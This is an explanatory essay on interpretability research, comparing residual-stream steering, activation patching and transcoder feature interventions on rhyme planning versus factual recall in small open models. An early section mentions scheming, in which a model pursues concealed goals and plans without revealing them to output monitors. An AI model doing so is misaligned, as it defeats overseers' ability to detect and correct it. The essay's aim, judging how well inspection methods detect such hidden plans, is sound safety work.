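# Why Residual-Stream Steering May Miss Planning but Recover Facts in Language Models

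## The residual stream, recalled facts and planned words

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Their basic training task is to predict the next token, so they might not look any further ahead. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models, often use rhyming couplets to test whether models do. The researchers know in advance where the rhyming word will fall and what it must sound like, while the words just before it usually leave several endings open.

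Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported that six methods acting on a small model's residual stream, its main internal channel of information, could not redirect a rhyme, although one of them did redirect a recalled fact. The paper concluded that models compute the two in fundamentally different ways. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported shifting the rhymes of a wide range of open models by adding one vector to the residual stream at one token. Either models store plans in a form that residual-stream methods mostly cannot reach, or the six methods failed for a more ordinary reason.

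The answer matters outside poetry because one worry in AI safety is scheming, in which a model works towards goals that it conceals. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, warn that tests of behaviour alone may underestimate this ability. The obvious remedy is to look inside the model, but finding no plan is weak evidence that there is none if the method often misses plans. Suppose a method finds a plan with probability $d$ when the model has one, and raises a false alarm with probability $f$ when it has none. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that there is a plan by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. With $f = 0.05$ and $d = 0.9$, the odds fall to about a tenth of what they were. With $d = 0.1$, they fall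 by only about 5%.

### How a transformer carries information

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a bank of simple computing units called neurons. Both parts take their input from the vector and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

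$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)},$$

where $a$ is the summed output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP. The stream does no processing of its own. What one layer writes into it stays available to all later layers, unless one of them writes the negative and so cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for what comes next.

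The residual stream has one vector for each token position at each layer. Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model on which Jacopin tried the six methods, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so a 20-token prompt produces 520 vectors. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Anyone who intervenes on the residual stream has to choose which layers and positions to change, and much of the disagreement over rhymes comes from differences in that choice.

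The MLPs work within a single position. Only attention heads move information from one token to another. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how strongly position $i$ draws on position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head takes from position $j$, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what information it moves.

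Because the sum runs only over the present position and earlier ones, adding words to a text never alters the vectors at earlier positions. If a model computes something at a line break, the result stays there while the model writes the next line, and the heads at every later word can use it. This makes it possible, at least in principle, for the model to hold a plan. The same structure limits experiments, because a change to the vector at one position can influence distant words only through heads in later layers that attend to that position. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up from September, reports that a change at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B still has nine attention layers ahead of it. A change after the final layer has none, so it can affect only the token directly after the altered position.

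### The capital of France and the starving rabbit

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model supplies "Paris". This is factual recall. The prompt names a subject, and the model produces an attribute of it that is missing from the prompt but stored in the model's weights from training. Recall can take more than one step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found an internal representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". When they swapped it for one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". But these steps follow one another through the layers, and the model must still give the answer as the very next word.

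In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme and make sense, and six words come before it. If the model has planned "rabbit" from the start of the line, it must keep that information usable across all six.

A model could improvise a rhyme, choosing the word only when it is due. It could write "His hunger was like a starving" with no particular ending prepared, and only then use the first line to determine the sound and pick a word that fits both sound and sense. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers expected to find improvisation, with one pathway for sense and another for rhyme meeting at the end of the line, but found evidence of planning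 instead.

Planning can be divided into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word before reaching it, and that representation causes the model to produce the word. In backward planning, the model chooses the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. For example, a line that will end in "rabbit" might include "like a starving", whereas one that will end in "habit" might be "His hunger was a powerful habit". Backward planning can involve choosing just one word. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" rather than "a", but only because "accountant" comes next.

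Definitions of planning in the literature differ slightly. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as an earlier position encoding properties of a later word, and call it "successful" only if the encoding helps cause the model to produce that word. Hanna and Ameisen include this causal requirement in their definition of planning. They also require the planned word to be more than one token ahead, so producing "Paris" immediately after "is" does not count, however strongly the model predicts it.

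Their example shows why they require both forward and backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well have a representation of Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing it may stop "Austin" from appearing two tokens later. If so, the model meets the test for forward planning. Backward planning would require that the representation of Austin also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely, since anyone can predict "is" without knowing the capital. A recalled fact can therefore look like a plan if one checks only whether the answer is represented early. The couplet is a better test because the intervening words can vary.

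The model might hold a particular word, such as "rabbit", or only the sound the line has to end on. Maar and colleagues mostly look for the sound, counting any word in the right rhyme family as a hit, while Lindsey and colleagues identified representations of particular words. A model could hold the sound from the first word of the line onward and still choose between "rabbit" and "habit" only when it reaches the end.

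### Predicting a word is not the same as planning it

A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, can predict a word several tokens ahead even when the model has not planned it. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan because it only has to add two at each step. From the activations at 4, the probe can learn to compute that 8 is due two steps later, even if the model does not represent 8 until that step. The same problem arises with the couplet. The activations at the end of the first line contain its sound and its subject, and a probe trained on enough verse might predict "rabbit" from those even if the model had not yet selected a word.

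Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) name the two possibilities in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* Under "pre-caching", a model computes something at the current token that doesn't help with the current prediction but will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that are most useful for the current token also happen to be useful for later ones, so later tokens are partly predictable even though the model hasn't prepared for them. Their experiments favoured breadcrumbs in models the size of GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models. A later test on Gemma 2, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), also favoured breadcrumbs. Linear maps trained to predict up to five tokens further ahead relied more on features with a direct use at the current token than on pre-cached features.

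If attention heads at the line break attend strongly to the word before it, they will copy information about that word, and a probe at the line break will find the rhyme there. Ma and Rui note that this can happen even if no later computation uses the copy. They therefore distinguish "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can detect, from causally active planning sites, where replacing the vector with one from a text that rhymes differently substantially redirects the rhyme.

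Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they tried, the output switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and mostly the animal did not change at all. This shows that what the probe detected at that token mostly did not determine the animal, although the models could still have held a choice elsewhere in the prompt, because the swap covered only one position.

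### Three places to intervene

Causal tests avoid this problem, but they have to be carried out somewhere, and the dispute over rhymes turns on three token positions.

The rhyme-setting word is the last word of the earlier line. In the carrot couplet that word is "it", although "rabbit" rhymes with the whole phrase "grab it". The newline is the line-break token that follows, where Lindsey and colleagues reported finding Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan. The final prompt token is the last token the model receives before it produces its next word, and which token that is depends on where the experimenter cuts the text.

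| Position | "The capital of France is" | Couplet, cut at the line break | Couplet, cut just before the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that fixes the answer | "France" | "it" | "it" |
| Newline | none | the line break | the line break |
| Final prompt token | "is" | the same line break | the end of "starving" |

The meaning of an effect on the rhyme depends on where the intervention is made. When the text is cut just before the rhyme, an intervention at the final prompt token acts directly on the choice of the next word. Jacopin observes in the September paper that success there is compatible with pure improvisation. The April paper had called this position the "planning site", but Jacopin corrected the label in July, noting that Anthropic's site was the newline. When the text instead stops at the line break, the newline is the final prompt token. An intervention there may change the first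 word of the new line simply because that word comes next, so the evidence about planning has to come from the word at the end of that line.

The rhyme-setting word is the hardest of the three to interpret. Maar and colleagues reason that an intervention there could not predictably change a rhyme many tokens later unless that position held some representation of the rhyme to come. But a model that improvises must also use the rhyme-setting word when it chooses a rhyme, so changing that word's vector will change its choice too. The middle of the line distinguishes the two cases, because only a model that plans should adapt it to the new ending. The newline is more informative, since a line break has no sound of its own. For an intervention there to change a rhyme six or seven words later, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that token and then used it.

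## What each method can detect in principle

After choosing a position and a layer, an experimenter has to decide how to change the activations there. Some methods add the same vector for every prompt. Others copy in activations from a second run of the model, or turn up or down features identified by a separately trained network. Each method relies on different assumptions about how a model would store a plan, and it can miss plans that don't fit them.

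### Adding a vector

The simplest method is activation addition. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, make a steering vector from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer $\ell$. Then they subtract one record from the other, multiply the difference by a coefficient $c$, and add the result to the stream of a new prompt, starting at a chosen position:

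$$x_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow x_i^{(\ell)} + c\,\big(h_{+,i}^{(\ell)} - h_{-,i}^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The model then runs as usual. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, a model that had completed "I hate you because" with an insult instead completed it with "you are so beautiful" and similar text. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, a vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At layer 6, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. A topic is easier to steer toward than a rhyme, because a wedding word counts anywhere in the completion, while a rhyme needs one of a few words in a specific position.

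Two prompts always differ in more ways than the intended one. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in sound and spelling, and the vector includes those differences. A difference-of-means vector reduces the problem by averaging. To steer from "-out" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, one might collect a set $A$ of first lines ending in "-ight" words and a set $B$ ending in "-out" words, record the stream at the same place in each, and compute

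$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} x(q).$$

Suppose each recorded vector is a sum $x = r + t$, where $r$ depends only on the rhyme and $t$ on everything else. If $t$ has the same average in both sets, it cancels and $v = r_A - r_B$. The method works well when changing the rhyme moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the line is about. If the direction varies from line to line, averaging removes part of the signal along with the noise.

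Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use directions both to read a model's state and to control it. They show the model texts that vary in some concept, such as honesty, inside a template that asks how much of the concept is present, and record the activation at the last token. They then pair up the texts, take the difference within each pair, and use principal component analysis to find the direction $v$ along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. The dot product $x^\top v$ gives a score for any new text. For control, they add or subtract $v$, amplify whatever already lies along it, or remove that component altogether:

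$$x \leftarrow x \pm v, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{sign}(x^\top v)\,v, \qquad x \leftarrow x - \frac{x^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v.$$

This procedure can find a direction without labels, but the direction of greatest variation may not represent the concept. Zou and colleagues also warn that a vector that detects a concept well may not control it. They consider steering every input the same way a drawback, and got better results from contrast vectors, which they recompute for each input by running the model on it with two opposing prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

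### Copying activations from another run

Causal mediation analysis was developed for cases where a treatment works partly through something else it causes. A drug might cause headaches, for instance, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches might also affect their health. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to gender bias. In the paper's example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1.

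To work out how much of that change passes through a component $z$, such as a neuron or an attention head, write $Y(p, z_q)$ for the ratio on prompt $p$ when $z$ has the value it takes on prompt $q$. With $b$ for the "nurse" prompt and $m$ for the "man" prompt, the total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{Y(m, z_m)}{Y(b, z_b)} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = \frac{Y(m, z_b)}{Y(b, z_b)} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \frac{Y(b, z_m)}{Y(b, z_b)} - 1.$$

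The total effect in the example is about 93. The direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while $z$ keeps its old value, and the indirect effect is the effect of changing only $z$. Vig and colleagues average these effects over many prompts. On one set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads were enough to match the indirect effect of all 144.

Measuring an indirect effect therefore means running the model on one prompt with an activation from another, which is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards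 "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. For a couplet, the donor might be a first line ending in "night" and the recipient one ending in "about". Patching position $i$ at layer $\ell$ means setting

$$x_i^{(\ell)}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow x_i^{(\ell)}(\text{donor}).$$

Patching copies the donor's entire vector, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate a direction. The copy includes the rhyme if the vector contains it, however the model encodes it. It also includes information the experimenter may not want, such as the subject of the donor's line.

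Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. If an output requires both activations A and B, copying A alone into a run that has neither has no effect. If either one is enough to produce the output, corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still present. Swapping a rhyme can run into both problems, since the intervention has to introduce the new rhyme and remove the old one.

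A patch at one place affects everything downstream of it. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route. In the version that *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes, the experimenter takes a "sender" head's output from the donor run and puts it into the recipient run, while freezing the other heads at their original values. The experimenter records what a later "receiver" component would compute from this mixture, then runs the recipient prompt once more with only the receiver changed. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalise this to any set of routes by giving each its own copy of the input. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ computes $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, which they rewrite as

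$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Changing $x_3$ alone then tests only the route through both layers. They used the technique on induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence. In a two-layer model, the simplest account of how these heads work explained only 28% of their effect, and an improved account explained 49%. For rhymes, path patching can test whether information goes from the rhyme-setting word through particular heads to the newline, as Ma and Rui did in Gemma 3 27B.

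### Suppressing and injecting features

To get around the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This is a substitute for the model's MLPs with up to 30 million features, of which only a small number are active on any one token. At each position it computes

$$a^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(\ell)}\, x^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(\ell' \to \ell)}\, a^{(\ell')}.$$

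The encoder takes the residual stream at layer $\ell$ as input, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The decoder approximates the MLP's output at that layer using features from that layer and all earlier ones. Training penalises both approximation errors and feature activity, so most features stay at zero.

Suppress-and-inject uses these features to steer the original model. Let $S$ be the features for the expected answer, $g$ a feature for a different one, and $d_f^{(\ell)}$ the vector that feature $f$ writes at layer $\ell$. At the chosen position, for each layer in a chosen range, the experimenter makes the change

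$$x_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow x_i^{(\ell)} - \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f^{(\ell)} + \beta\, d_g^{(\ell)}.$$

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and amplified "green". Jacopin suppressed all the features of the natural rhyme group and injected one from another group, repeating the test with the injection at each token in turn. Suppression often takes a feature below zero. Ameisen and colleagues commonly set a feature to the negative of its original value, which removes support for the old answer and also pushes the model away from it.

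A CLT only approximates the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT for it, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of their test cases. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose workings were known, CLTs could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, reproducing the behaviour while hiding how the model produced it. A CLT may therefore suggest a wrong account of how a plan forms even when one of its features steers the output well.

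### Why a plan must be somewhere in the stream

Take all the residual-stream vectors after layer $\ell$, one for each of the $n$ tokens in the prompt:

$$X^{(\ell)} = \big(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_n^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The remaining layers get information about the text only from $X^{(\ell)}$. Their weights are fixed, so the scores for the next token are a fixed function $F_\ell(X^{(\ell)})$. If an experimenter replaces every vector in $X^{(\ell)}$ with the vector at the same position in a donor prompt of the same length, the model must give the same scores as it gave for the donor. A plan that the model has formed by layer $\ell$ and will act on in later layers must therefore be somewhere in $X^{(\ell)}$.

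This holds exactly for the next token, but not necessarily for later words in the line, because the model runs all its layers again for every new token. The early layers at each new token attend to what the early layers computed for the prompt, which a patch at layer $\ell$ doesn't change. Reproducing the donor's whole line requires replacing the prompt's vectors at the earlier layers too. The plan is still in the residual stream, since attention heads at every layer take their input from it. But patching the rhyme-setting word only at layer 20 leaves its original vectors available to the first 20 layers at every later token.

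Replacing everything also proves very little, because it carries over the donor's first line, and even a model that improvised would then switch rhymes. To learn whether there is a plan, and where it is, the experimenter has to replace less, and the rhyme is then no longer guaranteed to switch. For a 20-token prompt, one layer of Gemma 2 2B holds 46,080 numbers. A patch at one position replaces 2,304 of them, and a steering vector at that position only shifts those 2,304 along a single direction.

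The same argument applies to CLTs. A CLT computes its features from the residual stream at the same position and layer, so it cannot detect anything there that the stream lacks. Its interventions also work by adding vectors to the stream. Making the same total change at each layer and position as suppress-and-inject, but without a CLT, would produce the same output. So if suppress-and-inject redirects a rhyme and a difference-of-means vector does not, the reason must be which vectors the experimenter added, where, and how many. A CLT may well be better at finding the right vectors, because it can supply a separate one for each word, and the experimenter can choose which to subtract based on the rhyme the prompt calls for.

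### A plan that has no single direction

A difference-of-means vector could miss a plan that is fully present in the residual stream. For example, suppose the stream consists of only two numbers. The model follows plan A when they have the same sign, $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and plan B when they have opposite signs, $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. All four states are equally common.

The states for plan A and plan B both average $(0,0)$, so the difference-of-means vector is zero, and a larger coefficient doesn't change that. A linear probe trained by logistic regression, the standard method, ends up with zero weights and gives every state a 50% chance of being plan A. A line drawn by hand can classify at most three of the four states correctly. Principal component analysis doesn't pick out a direction either, because the differences between A states and B states vary equally in all directions.

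Later layers could use this code easily. An MLP with four ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, can compute

$$|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|,$$

which is 2 for both A states and $-2$ for both B states. Patching transfers the plan too. If the recipient is at $(1,1)$ and the donor at $(1,-1)$, copying the donor's vector switches the model from A to B.

Subtracting $(1,1)$ and adding $(1,-1)$ has the same effect, and suppress-and-inject would do this if the CLT had a feature for each state. The threshold makes such features possible. For instance, a feature that is active only when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1 picks out $(1,1)$ alone. The net change is $(0,-2)$, which a steering vector could also add. But adding it to the other A state, $(-1,-1)$, gives $(-1,-3)$, whose numbers still have the same sign, so the plan stays at A. For that state, the experimenter would have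 to subtract $(-1,-1)$ instead. The intervention succeeds because the experimenter picks the vector to suit the current state, whereas a steering vector is the same for every state.

The example shows only that such a code is possible and is no evidence that any language model stores rhymes this way. Ma and Rui often predicted the coming rhyme with linear probes, and Maar and colleagues shifted rhymes with an averaged vector. Neither method would work if models stored rhymes only in this way.

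### Plans carried by attention

A plan might also consist in where attention heads look. Suppose the prompt lists some words that the poem may end on, and the model settles on one without copying it anywhere. Instead, a head at the end of the line attends to that word in the list and retrieves it. Leaving aside rescaling and the encoding of position, the head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$, and the resulting weight, are

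$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},$$

with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. The score depends on how well two vectors match, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. If an experimenter adds $v$ to position $j$, the score changes by $x_i^\top M v$, which may be positive for one $x_i$ and negative for another. Adding $v$ at every position gives

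$$(x_i + v)^\top M (x_j + v) = x_i^\top M x_j + v^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M v + v^\top M v.$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel when the head turns scores into weights. The remaining change, $v^\top M x_j$, favors certain tokens regardless of the query at position $i$. A fixed vector can therefore make a head attend more to words about weddings, for example, but it can't generally move the head's attention from whichever word it was on to another word on the list.

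An attention head computes its attention pattern from residual streams, so replacing the streams at every position with those from a donor run would reproduce the donor's pattern. Patching only one position may fail because attention depends on how well a query at one position matches a key at another.

CLTs have trouble with such a plan. Ameisen and colleagues fix attention patterns during their interventions at the values from the unmodified run. Their diagrams of a model's computation show what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. In their example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The diagram shows that the next word, "Sally", comes from the earlier "Sally", but not how the head found it. They say that in many cases this makes the diagrams essentially useless. Jacopin let the attention patterns change and measured the changes.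 This difference is in how the experiments were run, and someone using steering vectors can measure attention in the same way.

### What a failed intervention can mean

When an intervention leaves the rhyme as it was, there are at least eight possible explanations.

- The experimenter changed the wrong position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Lindsey and colleagues' intervention had an effect only at the newline.
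- The position was right but the layer was wrong. If the change comes too late, few or no later layers can act on it. If it comes too early, the model may not have formed the plan yet, and later layers may overwrite the change.
- There is a usable direction, but the estimate of it is poor, because there were too few prompts or because the two sets differed in something besides rhyme.
- No single direction captures the code, as in the example with four states.
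- The original plan is still in place and competes with the new one. On one Gemma prompt, Jacopin found that injecting a feature without suppressing the old rhyme changed the most affected head's attention 13 times less than doing both.
- The model holds redundant copies of the plan, or spreads it over several components. Ma and Rui saw no measurable effect from patching any single head at the newline in Gemma 3 27B, but a large one from patching five together.
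- The measure was too strict to register a partial effect.
- There was no plan.

Redundancy usually weakens an effect without hiding it completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed, leaving 30% to detect. Whether a study detects it depends on the measure. If an intervention raises the target word's score by 5, a word that had a probability of one in a million becomes almost 150 times more likely. But it still has only about a one in 7,000 chance of appearing, so a study that counts target words will record 0%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to track the difference between the scores of the new and old answers, at least when searching for where something happens. That measure can overstate an effect, because an intervention that simply damages the model also lowers the old answer's score.

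Steering vectors often fail for reasons that have nothing to do with planning. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, try to condense a set of worked examples into one vector, so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. Both are cases of the update

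$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \alpha\, h^{(\ell)} + \lambda v,$$

with $\alpha = 1$ for function vectors, which the experimenter adds to the stream, and $\alpha = 0$ for task vectors, which replace it. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, translating words and naming capital cities. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer, and for function vectors they also tried strengths from 0.5 to 64. Results still varied widely between models, and many models showed no improvement.

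The vectors in that study came from worked examples, so the failure rates may not carry over to difference-of-means vectors. But Da Silva and colleagues also cite Tan and colleagues, who tested vectors made from contrasting prompts and found that some concepts could not be steered at all. Naming capitals is factual recall, so vectors can fail for facts as well as plans.

This limits what we can conclude when several methods fail on the same model. With a detection rate of $d = 0.5$ and the earlier false-alarm rate of $f = 0.05$, one failure multiplies the odds of a plan by about 0.53. Six independent failures would multiply them by about 0.02, strong evidence against a plan. But methods that all act at the same position are not independent. If they would all succeed at the right position and all fail at the wrong one, six failures are no more informative than one, and the odds fall by only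 about half.

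## The experiment that redirected a fact but not a rhyme

In April 2026, Jacopin reported an attempt to repeat, on small models that anyone can download, the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues redirected Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes. Six methods failed before suppress-and-inject worked on some rhymes. The six failures were not independent, because the methods appear to have acted at the same token.

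Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when it had only one line of verse to continue. When a couplet came before that line, it rhymed 78% of the time, so Jacopin used four-line poems. The first two lines rhyme with each other, the third sets a new rhyme, and the fourth stops before its last word. In the main example, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about," and the fourth is "And found a hidden passage" followed by a space. The expected ending is a word like "out" or "shout".

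In the poem, only a space separates "passage" from the rhyme, so the model has to produce the rhyme as its next word. But candle-mi's *Examples*, the documentation for the software library behind these experiments, describes the model as deciding at "passage" on a rhyme that is still several tokens away.

### Six attempts to change the rhyme

Each method had a particular target word, and an attempt counted as a hit only if that word became Gemma's top prediction. The appendix to Jacopin's paper describes the methods as follows.

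| Method | What went into the residual stream | Result, apart from 0% hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximum activation | CLT features, after a search for the token where each was most active in a rhyming poem | The features stood for broad themes, such as nature and the outdoors |
| 2. Decoder match | CLT features whose vectors best matched the target word's embedding | Gibberish at high strength, or features for related meanings |
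| 3. Activity plus match | CLT features that were active at the chosen token and also matched the word | Almost no features met both conditions |
| 4. Clamping | The features from method 3, held on over several layers | Broad themes again |
| 5. Contrastive vectors | The average difference between poems from two rhyme groups | No hits at any strength |
| 6. Activation patching | The whole vector from another poem | The natural word's score fell by 9.72 |

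An embedding is the vector that represents a word in the model's vocabulary. One version of Method 2 used the dot product, and the other used cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. The dot product favoured features with very long vectors, and these overwhelmed the residual stream.

Jacopin tested the contrastive vectors most thoroughly. He ran 120 pairs of rhyme groups at seven strengths from 0 to 16, with three samples of each, for a total of 2,520 trials. The 360 trials at strength 0 were in effect controls, because the vector adds nothing at that strength.

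Patching had a large effect, but it never made the target word rank first. The scores are logits, and relative probability depends on them exponentially, so a fall of 9.72 makes the natural word about 16,600 times less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same.

### The fact that moved

To check that the tools worked, Jacopin tried a contrastive vector on a fact, using the residual stream for France minus the residual stream for Germany. Injecting this vector at any layer reportedly changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", which had a probability of 39.3%. The same procedure on 20 rhyme groups never produced a probability above 0.5%.

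The 39.3% figure needs some caution because, according to candle-mi, it is also the probability that Llama 3.2 1B gives to "Paris" after "The capital of France is" with no steering. The match could be a coincidence, or one number may have been recorded as the other. In Gemma, the unsteered probability of "Paris" is only 3.9%, so there would have been little to redirect. If the test used Llama, it shows that contrastive steering works in a different model from the one in which the six methods failed. The sign is also odd, since adding France minus Germany should make the model favour Paris, and getting Berlin would require subtracting the vector. These problems leave the size of the contrast uncertain, but they don't cast doubt on whether vectors can steer facts.

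A second factual experiment used patching, this time definitely on Llama. Jacopin started with 1,866 pairs of prompts based on CounterFact, a standard collection of factual statements, and kept the 89 pairs where Llama answered both prompts correctly. Jacopin then replaced the stream at the subject's tokens with the stream from the other prompt, four layers at a time.

| Layers patched | Patches that changed the prediction |
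|---|---|
| 0–3 | 134 of 596 (22.5%) |
| 4–7 | 124 of 596 (20.8%) |
| 8–11 | 105 of 596 (17.6%) |
| 12–15 | 0 of 596 |

When a patch changed the prediction, it produced exactly the other prompt's answer 48.3% of the time, including patches to tokens outside the subject. Most of the other changes were to a related answer, such as a different car maker when the subject was Ferrari. Patching the subject tokens changed the prediction 4.5 times as often as patching the rest of the sentence.

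Jacopin interprets the last row to mean that Llama's answer is irreversible by layer 12. A simpler reading is that the final prompt token's position already holds the necessary information about the subject by then, so changing the subject no longer affects the answer. Either way, residual-stream patching scored 0% on facts at the wrong layers, which doesn't show that facts are missing from the residual stream.

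### The case for two kinds of computation

The France vector is meant to check that the steering method can work at all. If the same procedure changes a fact but none of 20 rhymes, the failure on rhymes is less likely to come from a programming error or a generally ineffective technique, and more likely to come from what the experimenter is trying to steer.

On Jacopin's account, a fact lies along a direction in the residual stream, and adding enough of that direction changes the answer. On this account, a planned rhyme has no such direction because the model encodes it in sparse features, and attention heads carry it to the output by changing which positions they attend to. The four-state code and the head that picks a word from a list both showed that such a plan is possible in principle. If models do plan this way, better averages or stronger steering won't help, and researchers who rely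 on steering vectors will routinely miss plans.

The success of suppress-and-inject seemed to confirm this. Jacopin compared the vectors of all 425,984 features in one of Gemma's CLTs with the embedding of every token, kept the 287 features whose closest token was an ordinary English word, and used a pronouncing dictionary to sort them into 35 rhyme groups. Similar searches for features specific to code and cooking found none. In the example poem, suppressing the "-out" features and injecting one for "around" at the final prompt token raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 45.7%. The same change at any earlier token had almost no effect. In the best case in Llama, the probability of "that" reached 77.7%.

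Attention seemed to link the plan to the output. Jacopin measured how suppress-and-inject changed the attention of all 208 heads in Gemma. Head 5 in layer 21 (L21:H5) changed most. Its weight on what the paper calls the planning site fell from 0.316 to 0.270. Injection without suppression reduced the weight by only 0.0035, about a thirteenth as much. Jacopin explains that suppression clears the channel and injection fills it, though the comparison comes from a single poem.

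In Llama, five heads were among the most affected in at least two of the poems. They were all in layers 5 to 11, and none was among the ten heads most involved in factual recall, which were in layers 9 to 15.

Facts and rhymes also responded differently to the strength of the intervention. Facts had a threshold at about 1.2 times the natural distance between the two sets of activations, below which the model absorbed most of the change within one or two layers (81% in Llama and 92% in Gemma). Rhymes had no threshold, and attention shifted roughly in proportion to the strength until it levelled off at around 15.

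### Most of the failed methods used sparse features too

This account requires a cleaner comparison between residual-stream methods and sparse features than the experiment provides. According to the appendix, the first four methods all inject CLT features, and only contrastive vectors and patching work on the stream without them. The main text of Jacopin's paper lists contrastive steering vectors in place of the decoder match, but half the methods there still involve CLT features.

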